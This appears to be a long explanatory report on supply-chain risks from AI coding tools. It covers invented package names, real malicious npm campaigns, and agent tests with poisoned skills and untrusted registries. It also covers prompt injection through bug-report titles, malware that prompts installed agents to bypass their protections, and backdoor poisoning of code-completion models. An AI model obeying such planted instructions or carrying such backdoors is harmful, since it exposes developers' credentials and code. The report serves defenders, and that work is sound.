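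Rust has the highest reported rates for well-known commercial models, but these rates overstate the threat. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (Zheng, Guan and Liu, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus, and found that 22.23% of their references to crates, as Rust calls its packages, were to crates that don't exist. In 45% of these cases, the model had treated part of an existing library as a separate crate. Some of the rest may be errors in reading the output, since five of the ten most frequent invented names are a standard Rust name with a stray "t" in front. Mentioning a crate in Rust code also doesn't download it, because somebody has to add it to the project's list of dependencies first.

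### Agents that can look names up

A coding agent can search the web, query a registry, or see an installation fail, so it should invent fewer package names than a model working from memory. Measurements so far suggest that it does, but the evidence is limited.

The most useful figures from 2026 come from the control group in *Harmless Yet Harmful* (Hsu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a study on manipulating agents. The researchers gave three coding agents, Claude Code, OpenCode and OpenHands, ordinary instructions, and between 1.1% and 2.0% of responses contained an invented package. The agents apparently all used the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which had a rate of 3.5% when the researchers tested it without an agent. The agents' tools may explain the difference, but the researchers did not test that, and results for the model alone differ by at least as much between studies. *Trust Me, Import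 This* (2026) tested the same model on the same set of requests, also with ordinary instructions, and found no invented packages.

Park looked at web search more directly in 2025. He gave 100 web-development tasks to eleven models, picked the ten tasks that had produced the most invented names, and ran those by hand through coding agents. The agents invented roughly half as many names as the models had. Cursor, a programming tool that Park connected to live documentation and web search, invented fewer still, but not zero. Ten tasks are very few, and choosing the worst ones exaggerates the benefit, because some will have scored badly by chance and would probably have produced fewer invented names on a second attempt even without new tools.

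Neither study tested agents built on the strongest current models, with registry search switched on, across a large set of ordinary requests. For now, a reasonable guess is that an agent in normal use invents package names in 1–2% of responses, but the true rate could be much higher or lower.

### Why models invent names

A language model writes a package name as it writes any other text, by repeatedly predicting a likely next fragment, without checking a package registry. Package names follow loose conventions and often describe what the package does, so a model can easily produce one that looks right.

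An invented package name is often the model's most likely output rather than an unlucky random choice. When Spracklen and colleagues stopped models from choosing unlikely tokens, the rate of invented names rose slightly. Very high sampling temperatures also raised the rate, to 31.8% for GPT-3.5. When asked whether a given name was a valid Python package, three of the four models tested were right more than 75% of the time. They could often identify an invented name, but nothing had prompted them to check while they were writing code.

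Some invented package names combine parts of real ones. Park saw this mostly when a task called for several new or unusual packages at once. One example is react-codeshift, which Aikido traces to two real packages, jscodeshift and react-codemod. A security researcher has since claimed the name on npm.

Mismatches between import names and package names cause counting errors, and they are also another likely cause of invented names. Importing "cv2" is correct, but a model that has seen the import thousands of times may also try to install a package of that name. A similar problem occurs with npm, because the JavaScript framework Ember has modules whose names look exactly like npm packages but which come inside Ember's main package. All five models Churilov tested treated four of these modules as packages to install. He suggests that Python's mixed naming styles and separate import names explain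 why the newer models do worse in Python than in JavaScript.

Shared training text could explain why different companies' models invent the same package names. If a popular tutorial calls a package by an informal name, every model that learns from the tutorial may pick up the error. The 104 shared names fit this explanation. But only 18% of the names invented by either Haiku or Sonnet were common to both, even though the two models come from the same company and presumably share much of their training text. For DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, which come from different companies, the figure was 34%. Shared text probably accounts for the core of frequently invented names, but far fewer of the rare ones.

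The spelling of invented names also suggests more than one cause. In the 2024 study, only 13.4% of invented Python names were within two letters of a real package, and 48.6% differed by six or more. Most were therefore not misspellings, and a tool that looks for misspellings of popular packages would miss them. Among Churilov's 104 shared names, however, 54 were one letter away from a registered package. Near-misses may be the errors that several models are most likely to make independently. npm also has about 4.2 million names and PyPI has 857,000, so many plausible names will be close to a registered one.

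Crowded registries also complicate the evidence that models confuse programming languages. Spracklen and colleagues found that 8.7% of invented Python package names were real JavaScript packages, while less than 1% matched packages in eight other registries combined. Models probably mix up the two languages, which often appear in the same projects. But npm, the JavaScript registry, is by far the largest, so some matches must be coincidence. In Rust, Zheng and colleagues judged that 38.9% of the frequent inventions, excluding misplaced library parts, used names from other languages or operating systems.

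The size of a registry affects the hallucination rate, because standard rates don't count a made-up name that happens to match an existing package. Krishna and colleagues point out that such a match is more likely on npm than in a smaller registry, which may be part of the reason JavaScript does well in their results. In these cases, the developer still gets a package that nobody chose for the job.

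Deleted packages explain very few of the invented names. A model could reproduce the name of a package that has since disappeared from the registry, but Spracklen and colleagues could trace only 133 of 76,489 invented Python names to such packages.

They had more reason to suspect that models struggle with packages newer than their training data, since all 16 models did worse in Python on topics that were popular in 2023 than on older ones. But Churilov's models, released in late 2025 and 2026, show the same gap on the same requests, even though 2023 was no longer recent for them. On the two sets written from package descriptions, their rates were 5.44% for the newer set and 4.79% for the older one. The newer set leaves out packages that were already among the most popular in earlier years, so its packages probably appear less often in training text. Obscurity would explain the gap in both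 studies, and also why Park's agents had the most trouble with niche and fast-changing tools.

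## Have attackers used invented package names?

Slopsquatting is easy to attempt because models repeat many of the names they invent and outsiders can register plenty of them. There is much less evidence that attackers do it. To confirm an attack, investigators would have to show that models were producing the name before someone registered it, that the package was harmful, and that a victim installed it on a model's advice. Researchers have registered harmless packages under invented names and counted the downloads, and security companies have found hundreds of harmful packages whose names look invented. None of the cases below has evidence for all three points.

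### Harmless demonstrations

Bar Lanyado began the best-known test in December 2023. He had noticed that models kept recommending a Python package called huggingface-cli, which did not exist on PyPI, so he registered the name and uploaded an empty package. He also uploaded a package with a nonsense name to estimate how many downloads came from scanners that automatically fetch new releases. In *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, Lanyado reported more than 30,000 genuine downloads of huggingface-cli in three months. *Hallucination Creates Security Holes*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives a figure of more than 15,000 for about the same period.

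Neither figure shows why people installed the package. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, has a real tool called huggingface-cli, but developers get it by installing the package huggingface_hub, as The Register's *AI hallucinates software packages and devs download them* (2024) explains. Someone who knew the tool could easily have guessed the wrong package name without asking a model, and the comparison with the nonsense name doesn't rule that out. Installation instructions for an Alibaba research project also told readers to install huggingface-cli, so anyone who followed them was relying on Alibaba rather than a model. The Register blames AI for the error in the instructions, but neither it nor Lanyado shows how the name got there.

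Mistakes in ordinary documentation can attract just as many downloads. In *npx Confusion* (2026), Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido, describes searching npm packages for commands that would download and run a package nobody had registered. He registered 128 of these names, and they had 121,539 downloads between July 2025 and January 2026. openapi-generator-cli had the most, with 48,356. Like huggingface-cli, it is a natural guess for a real tool whose package has a different name. Models may have repeated some of these mistakes, but the documentation alone could explain the downloads.

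Another name that Eriksen claimed, react-codeshift, has a clearer link to a model. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen (2026) traced it to a single change on GitHub in October 2025. The change added 47 AI-written "skills" (instruction files for coding agents), apparently without human review. At least two included instructions to run react-codeshift with npx, which downloads and runs an npm package in one step.

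By the time Eriksen claimed the name on 14 January 2026, 237 repositories contained the instruction. Most were direct copies of the original repository. One user had copied the file into more than 30 projects, and somebody had translated it into Japanese. All 237 trace back to a single invented package name. An agent that reads such a file may request the package even if its model would never have invented the name.

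The empty package had about 74 downloads on its first day. That is normal, since scanners and registry mirrors download each new release 60–100 times. Downloads of an unused name then usually stop, but react-codeshift had another twelve over the next five days. Eriksen concluded that these came from agents following the instruction. He may be right, but the count doesn't show who downloaded the package, and the twelve could have come from a few curious readers or late scanners. The evidence that agents tried to install the package is weaker than the fairly good evidence that a model invented its name.

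### How many invented names get registered?

Churilov was able to study registrations on a larger scale because he accidentally published his list of names that all five models had invented. He had sent the list privately to PyPI's security team and Socket on 29 April 2026, and it was public from 30 April until 7 November. If attackers look for such lists, they should have registered the leaked names more often than similar names he never published.

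Churilov settled on his method before checking the registries. By 7 November, people had registered 25 of the 2,282 names that the models had invented in April. They had registered one of the 104 names now on the shared list (1.0%) and 24 of the 2,178 others (1.1%). His main test compared the leaked names with names that exactly four models had invented, accounting for how common and how long the names were. In this comparison, people had registered none of the 87 leaked names and two of the 101 others.

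This is only weak evidence that the leak made no difference. With so few names, the test could reliably detect only a large effect, such as a rise from 1% to about 10.5%. Few attackers may have seen the list, since one archived copy had only 20 downloads. Outsiders could also have registered at most 53 of the 104 names, which makes an effect even harder to detect. PyPI's security team told Churilov that its rules left 41 names on his earlier, longer list open to registration, and Socket's review left 12 open on npm.

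The motives behind the registrations are also mostly unclear. One package contained malware, and npm removed it. Two were empty, and one of those was openly registered to reserve the name. Churilov did not inspect the other 22, and some may be ordinary projects whose developers chose the same name by chance. Even the attacker behind the malicious package may have been imitating a similar real package without consulting a model.

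Cost probably doesn't explain why so few names were taken. Registration is free, and Churilov estimates that he spent about $1,160 on model fees for his whole test.

At least 23 further names that the models suggested had hosted malware before he ran the test, 13 on npm and 10 on PyPI. Attackers have therefore used some of the same names that models suggest. But this would happen even without slopsquatting, since typosquats and models' errors both tend to resemble the names of popular packages. Models may also have learned some of the names from the malicious packages or from articles about them. npm has replaced its 13 with placeholders, so a developer who installs one of them today would not get the old malware.

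Raj and Sahu also use the terms "squats" and lookalikes for existing PyPI packages that their models recommended. Their detector relied mainly on how many maintainers a package listed and whether it linked to GitHub, and they did not look for malicious code, so its warnings are not evidence of attacks. Of its 90 warnings about existing packages, 36 were about a single name, pil, which resembles the import name of the image-processing package Pillow.

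### PhantomRaven

In October 2025 Koi Security (2025) reported 126 malicious npm packages with more than 86,000 downloads in total, and called the campaign PhantomRaven. Each package contained only a harmless "Hello, world!" script, but listed a dependency at an outside web address. npm fetched that dependency from the attacker's server and ran its install script, which collected information about the machine. The new defaults in npm v12 would block both the download and the install script.

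Koi presented PhantomRaven as slopsquatting, mainly because of how the names looked. One package was called unused-imports, while the real package is eslint-plugin-unused-imports. A model could plausibly shorten the name that way, but so could a person, and Koi did not report testing whether any model did. Koi also found other packages that depended on PhantomRaven packages and said their developers had followed AI recommendations, but it did not explain how it knew this.

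Later research explains many of the names in other ways. *The Return of PhantomRaven* (Misal and Raj, 2026) identified 88 more packages, which appeared between November 2025 and February 2026. It too called the campaign slopsquatting, but described one group of names as a bet that developers would leave out the first part of a package's name, a mistake people can make without a model. Sonatype's *PhantomRaven* (2025) added 83 packages to the original campaign and said that the packages imitated companies such as Adobe and Airbnb. One had the version number 99.0.0, a typical sign of dependency confusion, in which the package manager installs the higher version.

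Dependency confusion also fits what is known about the packages' author. Paul McCarty, a researcher at the malware-tracking site OpenSourceMalware, says in a podcast episode (OpenSourceMalware, 2026) that the packages came from a known bug-bounty researcher, someone who reports security weaknesses to companies for a reward, and that this person mostly works on dependency confusion. The author contacted Misal and Raj's company, Endor Labs, and denied any malicious intent, saying the data was meant to prove to organisations that they were vulnerable.

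Koi said that the packages were stealing npm tokens and GitHub credentials. Misal and Raj later wrote that no actual secrets or credentials appear to have left the affected machines. They had samples from every wave, and 257 of the 259 lines of code were identical in all of them. The package author's conduct was still hard to defend. The code secretly collected email addresses, network addresses and details of build pipelines, nothing in the packages identified them as research, and the author could have replaced the code with something worse at any time.

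The download total is also a poor guide to the number of victims. At Eriksen's rate of 60–100 automatic downloads per release, scanners and mirrors would account for roughly 7,600 to 12,600 of the 86,000 downloads if each package had one release, and more if some had several.

There are other cases like PhantomRaven. McCarty estimates that between October 2024 and January 2025, bug-bounty researchers were behind 25–41% of the malicious packages added to OSV, a public database of security problems in software. Churilov used OSV records to identify malware, so the harmful registration in his study could also be a researcher's work.

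### The August 2026 npm campaign

In early August 2026 an attacker published nearly 800 malicious npm packages within about 48 hours. OpenSourceMalware's *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages* counts 788, and Socket's *Flooding Dropper* (2026) lists 789. Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* (2026) gives 846 "components", probably because Sonatype counted multiple versions of some packages.

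These packages were more clearly dangerous than PhantomRaven's. The one OpenSourceMalware examined most closely posed as a payments kit for mobile apps. It downloaded further malware for Windows, macOS or Linux when a program loaded it. It needed no install script, so npm's new default would not have stopped it.

OpenSourceMalware's headline called the campaign slopsquatting, but its article said only that the names "appear to use AI slop squatted, or randomly generated typo-squatting package names". The Hacker News (2026) quoted this sentence and attributed it to McCarty. Loupia's (2026) French headline, *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA*, omits the uncertainty and states that the packages exploit AI hallucinations. None of these reports describes a test of whether models produce the names, or identifies a victim who followed a model's suggestion.

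Sonatype's description of the names makes slopsquatting a less likely explanation. The attacker seems to have generated them automatically by combining terms such as "bigops" and "bnpl" (short for "buy now, pay later") with other words, producing names like dolyame-boxy-desktop-bnpl-card-gallery. A model is unlikely to produce such a long, arbitrary name often enough to be useful to an attacker.

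The August campaign may instead have been an attempt at dependency confusion. OpenSourceMalware suspects that it grew out of an earlier campaign, Moika, which published more than 250 packages, targeted particular organisations and used version numbers such as 99.9. Many of the August packages had versions beginning with 35, high enough to outrank most internal packages. The macOS malware also contained web addresses belonging to Russian financial companies. The attacker may have been guessing at package names those companies use internally, though nobody has shown that any of the guesses were right.

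A stronger candidate for slopsquatting is Events Channel, a malicious npm package discussed on McCarty's podcast. It had 168,000 downloads by June 2026 and was still available, although McCarty had reported it. He believes a model invented the name, and he found it in home-made MCP servers, programs that connect AI tools to other software. Developers may well have used models to write some of these servers. But an older package was named Event Channel, and McCarty's co-host called the malicious one a typosquat. McCarty showed no model output containing the name and said he did not know how it had got into those servers.

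### A rough estimate of exposure

Churilov's data makes it possible to estimate how often a model's answer would include an invented name that somebody has since registered. Claude Haiku 4.5 invented at least one name in 2.34% of generations, and people registered about 1.1% of all the invented names within roughly six months:

0.0234 × 0.011 ≈ 0.00026, or about 1 in 3,900 generations.

The rates for the other four models give results between about 1 in 4,200 and 1 in 2,700.

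The calculation assumes that real requests resemble the test requests, that each affected answer contains one invented name, and that the model still invents the same names six months later. It also assumes that the registered names come up as often as the rest. This matters a great deal because the 104 shared names appeared about 26 times each in Churilov's data, while the others averaged fewer than two appearances. An attacker who registered one typical shared name could reach roughly 1 in 7,700 generations across the five models. Exposure could therefore rise sharply if attackers started choosing names that models invent often.

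Most of the registered packages are not known to be harmful, so the result is not an infection rate. Counting only the one package known to contain malware, which npm has removed, gives about 1 in 98,000 generations. That estimate may be too low, because Churilov did not count a name as invented if a malicious package already used it when he ran his test. A developer or agent would also have to install the package, and he did not measure how often people install the packages that models suggest, so his figures cannot be used to estimate the number of victims.

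## What changes when a coding agent installs packages itself?

A package name in a model's answer does no harm until someone installs the package. When models only made suggestions, a developer had to run the install command and might notice a strange name first. A coding agent can choose, install and run a package before a developer sees its name.

Suppose a developer downloads the photo tool's source code and tells an agent to set it up. The agent reads the README (the project's introductory documentation) and the list of dependencies, then works out which packages the tool needs and where to get them. It runs the install command with the developer's permissions, which often give access to passwords and keys, then starts the program to check that it works. A malicious package could run its code during the installation or that check, before the developer has looked at anything. Some agents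 ask for approval before each command, but developers can often turn this off.

Anyone who can change the text an agent reads may be able to influence what it installs, even if the project contains no malicious code.

### Strange names and untrusted sources

For *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, Bagmar and Saraf (2026) built small Python projects whose documentation or settings pointed to a bad package. They asked agents to set up each project and gave them no security advice. They tested nine combinations of seven models and four coding tools (Claude Code, GitHub's Copilot CLI, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Cursor), running each attack 10 or 30 times on each combination. An attack counted as caught only if the agent avoided it or warned about it before installing anything.

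| What was wrong | Combinations that caught it in at least 90% of runs |
|---|---|
| An obvious misspelling | 9 of 9 |
| Swapped letters in the project's dependency file | 9 of 9 |
| Two project files that disagreed about a name | 9 of 9 |
| An error message recommending an unrelated package | 9 of 9 |
| A misspelling with a persuasive explanation | 6 of 9 |
| A missing or changed hyphen or dot | 5 of 9 |
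| 377 misspelled names in one file | 3 of 9 |
| Dependency confusion | 5 of 9 |
| An untrusted registry on the internet | 3 of 9 |
| Settings that secretly changed the registry | 3 of 9 |
| An untrusted registry on the developer's own machine | 1 of 9 |
| An untrusted registry listed only in the dependency file | 1 of 9 |
| A version with a known vulnerability | 0 of 9 |

The agents were good at noticing wrong package names, except when the difference was as small as a missing hyphen, as in crossenv instead of cross-env. Cursor installed packages with such names in 28 of 30 runs, while Claude Opus 4.8 never did.

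The agents were worse at noticing an untrusted source. They seldom objected to an additional registry, perhaps because companies often tell package managers to use one. Five combinations reliably caught dependency confusion, which is a little better than Bagmar and Saraf suggest when they write that agents miss such attacks "almost everywhere". They acknowledge that an agent could reasonably mistake a registry on the developer's own machine for an ordinary development set-up.

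In 270 runs, no agent refused to install a version with a known vulnerability. Opus 4.8 often named the vulnerability, but only after installing the package. While a developer can still change a vulnerable version at that point, a malicious package could already have done damage.

The same model could do well in one tool and badly in another. Opus 4.8 caught the registry on the developer's machine in all 10 runs in Claude Code, but in only 9 of 30 in Copilot CLI. Sonnet 4.6 never caught the internet registry in Claude Code but always caught it in Copilot CLI. Bagmar and Saraf credit Claude Code's pause for approval in the first case and Copilot CLI's built-in security instructions in the second, but the tools differ in many ways and the researchers did not test those two features separately.

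Models often recognised a problem once asked to check. Sonnet 4.6 installed a data-collecting package in all ten runs of one test, then identified it every time the user requested a quick security review. Advance instructions also helped, but only with the risks they mentioned. With detailed warnings about names and sources, three OpenAI models caught the registry in the dependency file in 93% of runs, up from zero. The same warnings had no effect on whether models caught vulnerable versions. When the researchers told Sonnet 4.6 to check versions, it caught a vulnerable one in all ten runs, up from two.

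Bagmar and Saraf also built a defence for Claude Code that does not depend on the model's judgement. It checks each "pip install" command before the command runs, and blocks those where the name, source or version looks wrong. It caught ten of the eleven attacks they tried, missing only the misleading error message, which every agent had refused without the defence. Its name and source checks wrongly flagged 5 of the 1,000 most downloaded packages on PyPI. But they designed it for these particular attacks, and an agent that installs packages with a different command would bypass it.

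In a smaller test with npm and Rust packages, Opus 4.8 was the only model that refused an untrusted registry before installing anything, and it did so only when the registry was on the internet. The study did not test human developers, so it does not show whether they would have done better.

### Skills that steer the choice of package

The name react-codeshift spread through skills, which are instruction files that developers share in marketplaces and public repositories. An agent may load the same skill for many different tasks, so one altered file can affect a lot of code.

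*Trust Me, Import This* tested this with five open models of up to 32 billion parameters. The researchers altered a skill to favour a package whose name resembled that of a popular package for sending web requests. They then gave the models ordinary programming tasks related to the popular package and counted how often the lookalike name appeared in the code.

When the skill simply recommended the package, the name appeared in 2–88% of answers, depending on the model and the set of tasks. After an automated process rewrote the skill to be more effective, the range rose to 21–100%. Larger models were not safer. On the main set of tasks, the rate rose from 90% for the smallest of three related Qwen models to 100% for the largest.

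The evidence that such skills are hard to spot is weaker. For the main results, the researchers turned off the part of their method that rewarded subtle wording. The attack failed completely when they removed the package's name from the skill or disguised it heavily. A reviewer who checked every package mentioned in a skill would therefore have a fair chance of noticing the one used in the attack, although simple disguises of its name did little to reduce the attack's success.

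Automated scanners were less dependable. Of eight scans, two identified the altered skills as malicious, one rated them low risk and five found nothing. The researchers then used the warnings from the two successful scanners to revise the skill. One scanner no longer found a problem, and the other changed its verdict from malicious to suspicious. The revision reduced the attack's success rate on the model they used from 90% to 66%.

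These percentages are for names in generated code, and the study did not test whether an agent would then install the package. The study's models are also much weaker than those in today's leading agents. A stronger model might question an odd name, as Opus 4.8 did in Bagmar and Saraf's tests, or it might follow the skill more closely, as the larger Qwen models did.

### Invented repositories and skills

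Models invent repository addresses as well as package names. The address of a GitHub repository includes its owner's name, but developers often give an agent only the name of the project. If the model guesses the wrong owner and an attacker has registered that name, the agent may download the attacker's files. Spira, Cohen and colleagues call this HalluSquatting in *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026).

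Researchers asked six models for the command to download each of ten recent, popular projects and five older ones, 100 times per project and model. The models got the address wrong in 92.4% of answers about the recent projects but only 0.9% of those about the older ones, which had probably appeared in their training data. Many of the wrong addresses used the name of an existing GitHub user, which an attacker could not register. The owner's name was available to register in 27% of answers about recent projects, which better measures the opportunity for attackers.

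Searching the web first prevented most of these errors. In tests with Cursor's command-line tool, the agent found the right repository in 93.4% of runs when it searched and 0.9% when it didn't. It searched in about two-thirds of runs, though the rate varied with the model and how the user worded the request. Google's Gemini CLI searched in only about 15% of runs.

The researchers then tried the whole attack on six coding tools, using one project and 20 attempts per test. In 20–65% of attempts, the agent downloaded the planted repository and carried out its hidden instructions. Some tools did so only after the user asked an innocent follow-up question, such as how to run the project. Despite the paper's title, the researchers did not create a botnet, which is a network of hijacked computers. The copy they put online was harmless, and they added the hostile instructions only on their own machines.

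They found a similar weakness in OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant that can install skills from a marketplace called ClawHub. OpenClaw, using Sonnet 4.6 as its model, tried to install skills under unregistered names in 127 of 140 attempts. All 14 skills in this test had names likely to cause confusion, so the rate for a typical skill is probably much lower.

Most of the companies that Spira and colleagues contacted said the problem was outside the scope of their security programmes. GitHub replied that creating a repository under an available name is expected behaviour. Cursor said its programme excludes prompt injection, in which text from a stranger steers a model, and OpenAI said its programme excludes issues with model responses. Anthropic pointed out that the tools in the study belonged to other companies. OpenClaw's developers closed the report because their rules treat any skill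 a user installs as trusted. Each reply may be reasonable under the company's own rules, but together they leave nobody clearly responsible for preventing the wrong download.

A few replies were more encouraging. Google passed the report to a product team, and Cline, which makes an open-source coding agent, said it would consider adding warnings. ClawHub agreed that invented names are a supply-chain risk and was considering reserving risky names and making agents look up a skill before installing it. It also said its automated scans help block malicious skills, but Spira and colleagues cite research showing that simple techniques can evade such scans. They also cite a count of 824 malicious skills found on the site.

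### PromptMink

The three studies show what agents do in staged attacks, but not how often real attackers succeed. *Claude adds malware to crypto agent* (Pezo, 2026), written for the security company ReversingLabs, describes a real campaign called PromptMink. Over seven months, the company found more than 300 versions of 60 malicious or supporting packages, nearly all on npm.

The attackers used two layers of packages. The first offered useful functions for cryptocurrency projects and contained no malicious code, but it depended on the second, which stole files containing passwords and keys. When npm removed one of the malicious packages in October 2025, the attackers published the same code under another name that day and then updated the harmless-looking package to use it. Later versions also copied whole projects and gave the attackers remote access to victims' machines.

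On 28 February 2026, a change to a cryptocurrency trading program called openpaw-graveyard added one of the harmless-looking packages, @solana-launchpad/sdk, which brought in the malicious package @validate-sdk/v2. The change listed Claude Opus as a co-author. This shows that Claude helped make the change, but not whether Claude or the developer chose the package.

Pezo suspects that the attackers wrote the packages' documentation to appeal to coding agents. They promoted how well the packages worked, which could make them look like an ideal match to an agent searching for a particular function. The other known use also involved an AI. A bot on Moltbook, a site where AI agents post messages, wrote that @solana-launchpad/sdk had a function it needed.

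Two cases are weak evidence of the attackers' intentions, and persuasive documentation can also attract people. Pezo also says the campaign has deceived agents more successfully than humans, but gives no comparative figures. The evidence that the attackers used language models themselves is stronger, because one package's documentation still contained a model's question about whether to disguise the text further. Pezo attributes the campaign to Famous Chollima, a group linked to North Korea, based on its targets, servers and methods.

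### Attacks on the coding tools themselves

Attackers can also tamper with a coding tool before it reaches developers. In July 2025, someone added malicious code to the Visual Studio Code editor extension for Amazon Q, Amazon's coding assistant. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the extension's build settings contained a GitHub token with more access than it needed. The attacker used the token to add the code to the public repository, and the build process automatically included it in version 1.84.0.

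Amazon distributed that version to users, but an error in the malicious code stopped it from running. The company revoked the token, withdrew the release and published a clean version. An attacker's mistake also limited the damage in the axios case, but this one seems to have prevented any harm.

Amazon also addressed separate weaknesses in how Q handled hostile text. Updates on 17 and 29 July 2025 made Q ask for confirmation before running several commands that an attacker could have abused, according to another AWS bulletin (2025). A related problem came to light in June 2026. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) reports that a malicious project's settings could run commands if a user opened the project and agreed to trust it. Amazon has fixed that too.

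The attack on Cline probably began with a Claude-based agent that Cline's developers set up in December 2025 to sort bug reports. In *Clinejection*, the security researcher adnanthekhan (2026) found that anyone with a GitHub account could make the agent run code by putting instructions in a report's title. An attacker could then reach the credentials for publishing Cline.

He reported the flaw on 1 January and tried several more times to contact the company, but it did nothing until he published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the agent that day and replaced its publishing credentials. The next day, an anonymous person told the researcher that they had working credentials. He passed this on, and Cline assured him that the old ones no longer worked, but it had deleted the wrong npm token.

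On 17 February somebody used the surviving token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool. adnanthekhan presumes this person had exploited the same flaw. He had seen signs of tampering in Cline's build pipeline in late January and early February, which makes this likely but not certain. Cline later called its slow response to his first report "unacceptable".

The unauthorised version was the current release for about eight hours. According to Cline's security advisory, which Miggo reproduces, the only change was an install script that added OpenClaw to the user's machine. Cline says no malicious code reached users, which is true in the sense that OpenClaw is a legitimate program. But these users got an agent they hadn't asked for, and it can usually run commands and read files on their machines.

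The Hacker News (2026) reports that the incident did not affect Cline's editor extensions. Cline has since switched its npm releases to trusted publishing, the method used to publish axios's last good version.

### Malware that uses an agent already on the machine

In the attack on Nx, the agents became involved after the malicious package had been installed. Nx is a tool for building JavaScript projects, with about four million downloads a week. According to Snyk, an attacker changed its build pipeline on 24 August 2025 to send out the token used to publish its packages. Kurmi (2025) reports for the security company StepSecurity that malicious versions appeared on npm two days later and stayed there for just over five hours.

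The install script in these versions looked for the command-line agents Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q, according to Okta's *The s1ngularity attack*. If it found one, it prompted the agent to search the machine for sensitive files. JFrog's *Nx Supply Chain Attack Targets AI Tool Users* (2025) reports that the script tried to bypass the agents' built-in protections by starting them with a special setting. The malware then posted the stolen data in public repositories under the victims' own GitHub accounts. GitHub began disabling those repositories at 09:00 UTC on 27 August, CyberInsider reports.

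Kurmi calls this the first documented case of malware using AI command-line tools in this way, while Snyk says it was probably one of the first. The malware also stole keys and tokens without an agent's help, so it is unclear how much the agents added. Estimates of exposure are also rough. Kurmi says thousands of developers may have been exposed, and The Stack reports that developers at several organisations downloaded the malicious versions hundreds of times.

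npm v12 would block this install script by default, but malicious code elsewhere in a package could still start an agent.

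## Could poisoned training code make a model suggest insecure code?

Suppose the developer of the photo tool wants to encrypt users' pictures. A model that learned from poisoned code might suggest ECB, an encryption mode that leaves repeated patterns visible in the encrypted file. The code would run, and a package scanner would miss the flaw because it would be in the developer's own code rather than in a package.

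Poisoning is plausible because an attacker can publish a repository and make it look worth training on. Developers of early code-completion tools often chose training repositories by GitHub stars. *You Autocomplete Me* (Schuster, Song and colleagues, 2020) found that about 600 stars were enough to put a Python repository among the 5,000 most popular, and that several websites sold stars.

### What access an attacker needs

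In pretraining, a model learns from text and code, much of it from the public web, so an attacker needs no special access to plant text there. However, the planted text might not reach the training data.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often text planted in website comments would get that far. They sampled 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and simulated the comments rather than posting any. About 3.4% of the pages had comments. The software that extracts text from web pages kept 71.9% of the planted ones, and 5.5% of those passed the filters for language and quality:

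0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or about 0.13% of pages.

At that rate, an attacker would have to try commenting on roughly 190,000 random pages to get 250 comments into the training data, which is feasible with automated posting. The true rate may be lower, because some sites block automated comments in ways the study could not detect. The rate for code repositories may be very different, because an attacker there controls whole files and companies filter code differently from web pages.

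Fine-tuning comes later and uses a smaller set of examples to teach a model a particular job, such as completing Python code or following instructions. Some of these examples also come from public repositories, so an attacker can poison them without special access. Others are private, and an attacker might have to infiltrate a contractor that supplies them.

An attacker needs control of a model's files to tamper with its weights, the numbers it has learned. The attacker could get this through the server that trains the model or the editor plugin that contains it, or could publish a doctored model for people to download. Schuster and colleagues point out that developers seldom track changes to weights as they do for source code, which makes an alteration easy to miss. A signature on the file could reveal later tampering, but not poison that the model learned in training.

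Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes poisoned weights from malware that is hidden in a model's files and runs when someone loads the model. Ordinary malware scanners can look for hidden programs, but poisoned weights don't contain one.

### Experiments on code completion

In a 2021 USENIX Security paper, Schuster and colleagues poisoned two code-completion systems, one based on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and the other Microsoft's Pythia. They tried to make the systems suggest an insecure encryption mode called ECB, the outdated SSLv3 protocol for secure connections, or a weak way of turning passwords into encryption keys.

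After training on the poisoned data, the GPT-2 system made ECB its top suggestion in every test file, up from none, and SSLv3 in 90.5%, up from 2.2%. The attack worked less well on Pythia, which never made ECB its top suggestion and put SSLv3 first in 39.5% of files. Neither system became less accurate on ordinary code, so users would have had little reason to suspect an attack.

The researchers also tried to affect only certain projects. With poisoned data, the GPT-2 system made ECB its top suggestion in 49.5% of the targeted projects' files, but also in 22.0% of other files. Altering the weights directly was much more precise, with figures of 73.6% and 0.3%.

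In *TrojanPuzzle*, Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues (2023) studied two models that suggest longer pieces of code, one with 350 million parameters and one with 2.7 billion. They poisoned 0.2% of the fine-tuning data and tested four kinds of vulnerability. The smaller model gave at least one insecure suggestion out of ten for 41.9% of relevant prompts with the older attack and 20.4% with their new attack, TrojanPuzzle.

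*An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models* (2024), by Yan, Wang and colleagues, describes an attack called CodeBreaker. In one test, the attack trained a model to write web pages that could let an attacker run scripts in visitors' browsers. When a prompt contained the trigger phrase, the model gave at least one insecure suggestion among ten for 18 to 25 of 40 prompts, depending on the version of the attack and the length of training. Without the phrase, it did so for at most one of 40. When the trigger was a line of code instead, the model also produced the flaw for 3 to 16 of 40 prompts that lacked the trigger, which would make the attack easier to notice.

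TrojanPuzzle and CodeBreaker made the poison harder for security tools to spot. Their success rates can look higher than what a developer would experience, because the developer may see only one suggestion. In CodeBreaker, 24–46% of individual suggestions after the trigger phrase were insecure, which is still a high rate for a hidden flaw.

### The 250-document result

These experiments did not establish how much poisoned data an attacker would need to compromise a large model. If the attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, the attack would become less practical as training sets grew. Souly, Rando and colleagues, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested whether attackers need a fixed share in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025).

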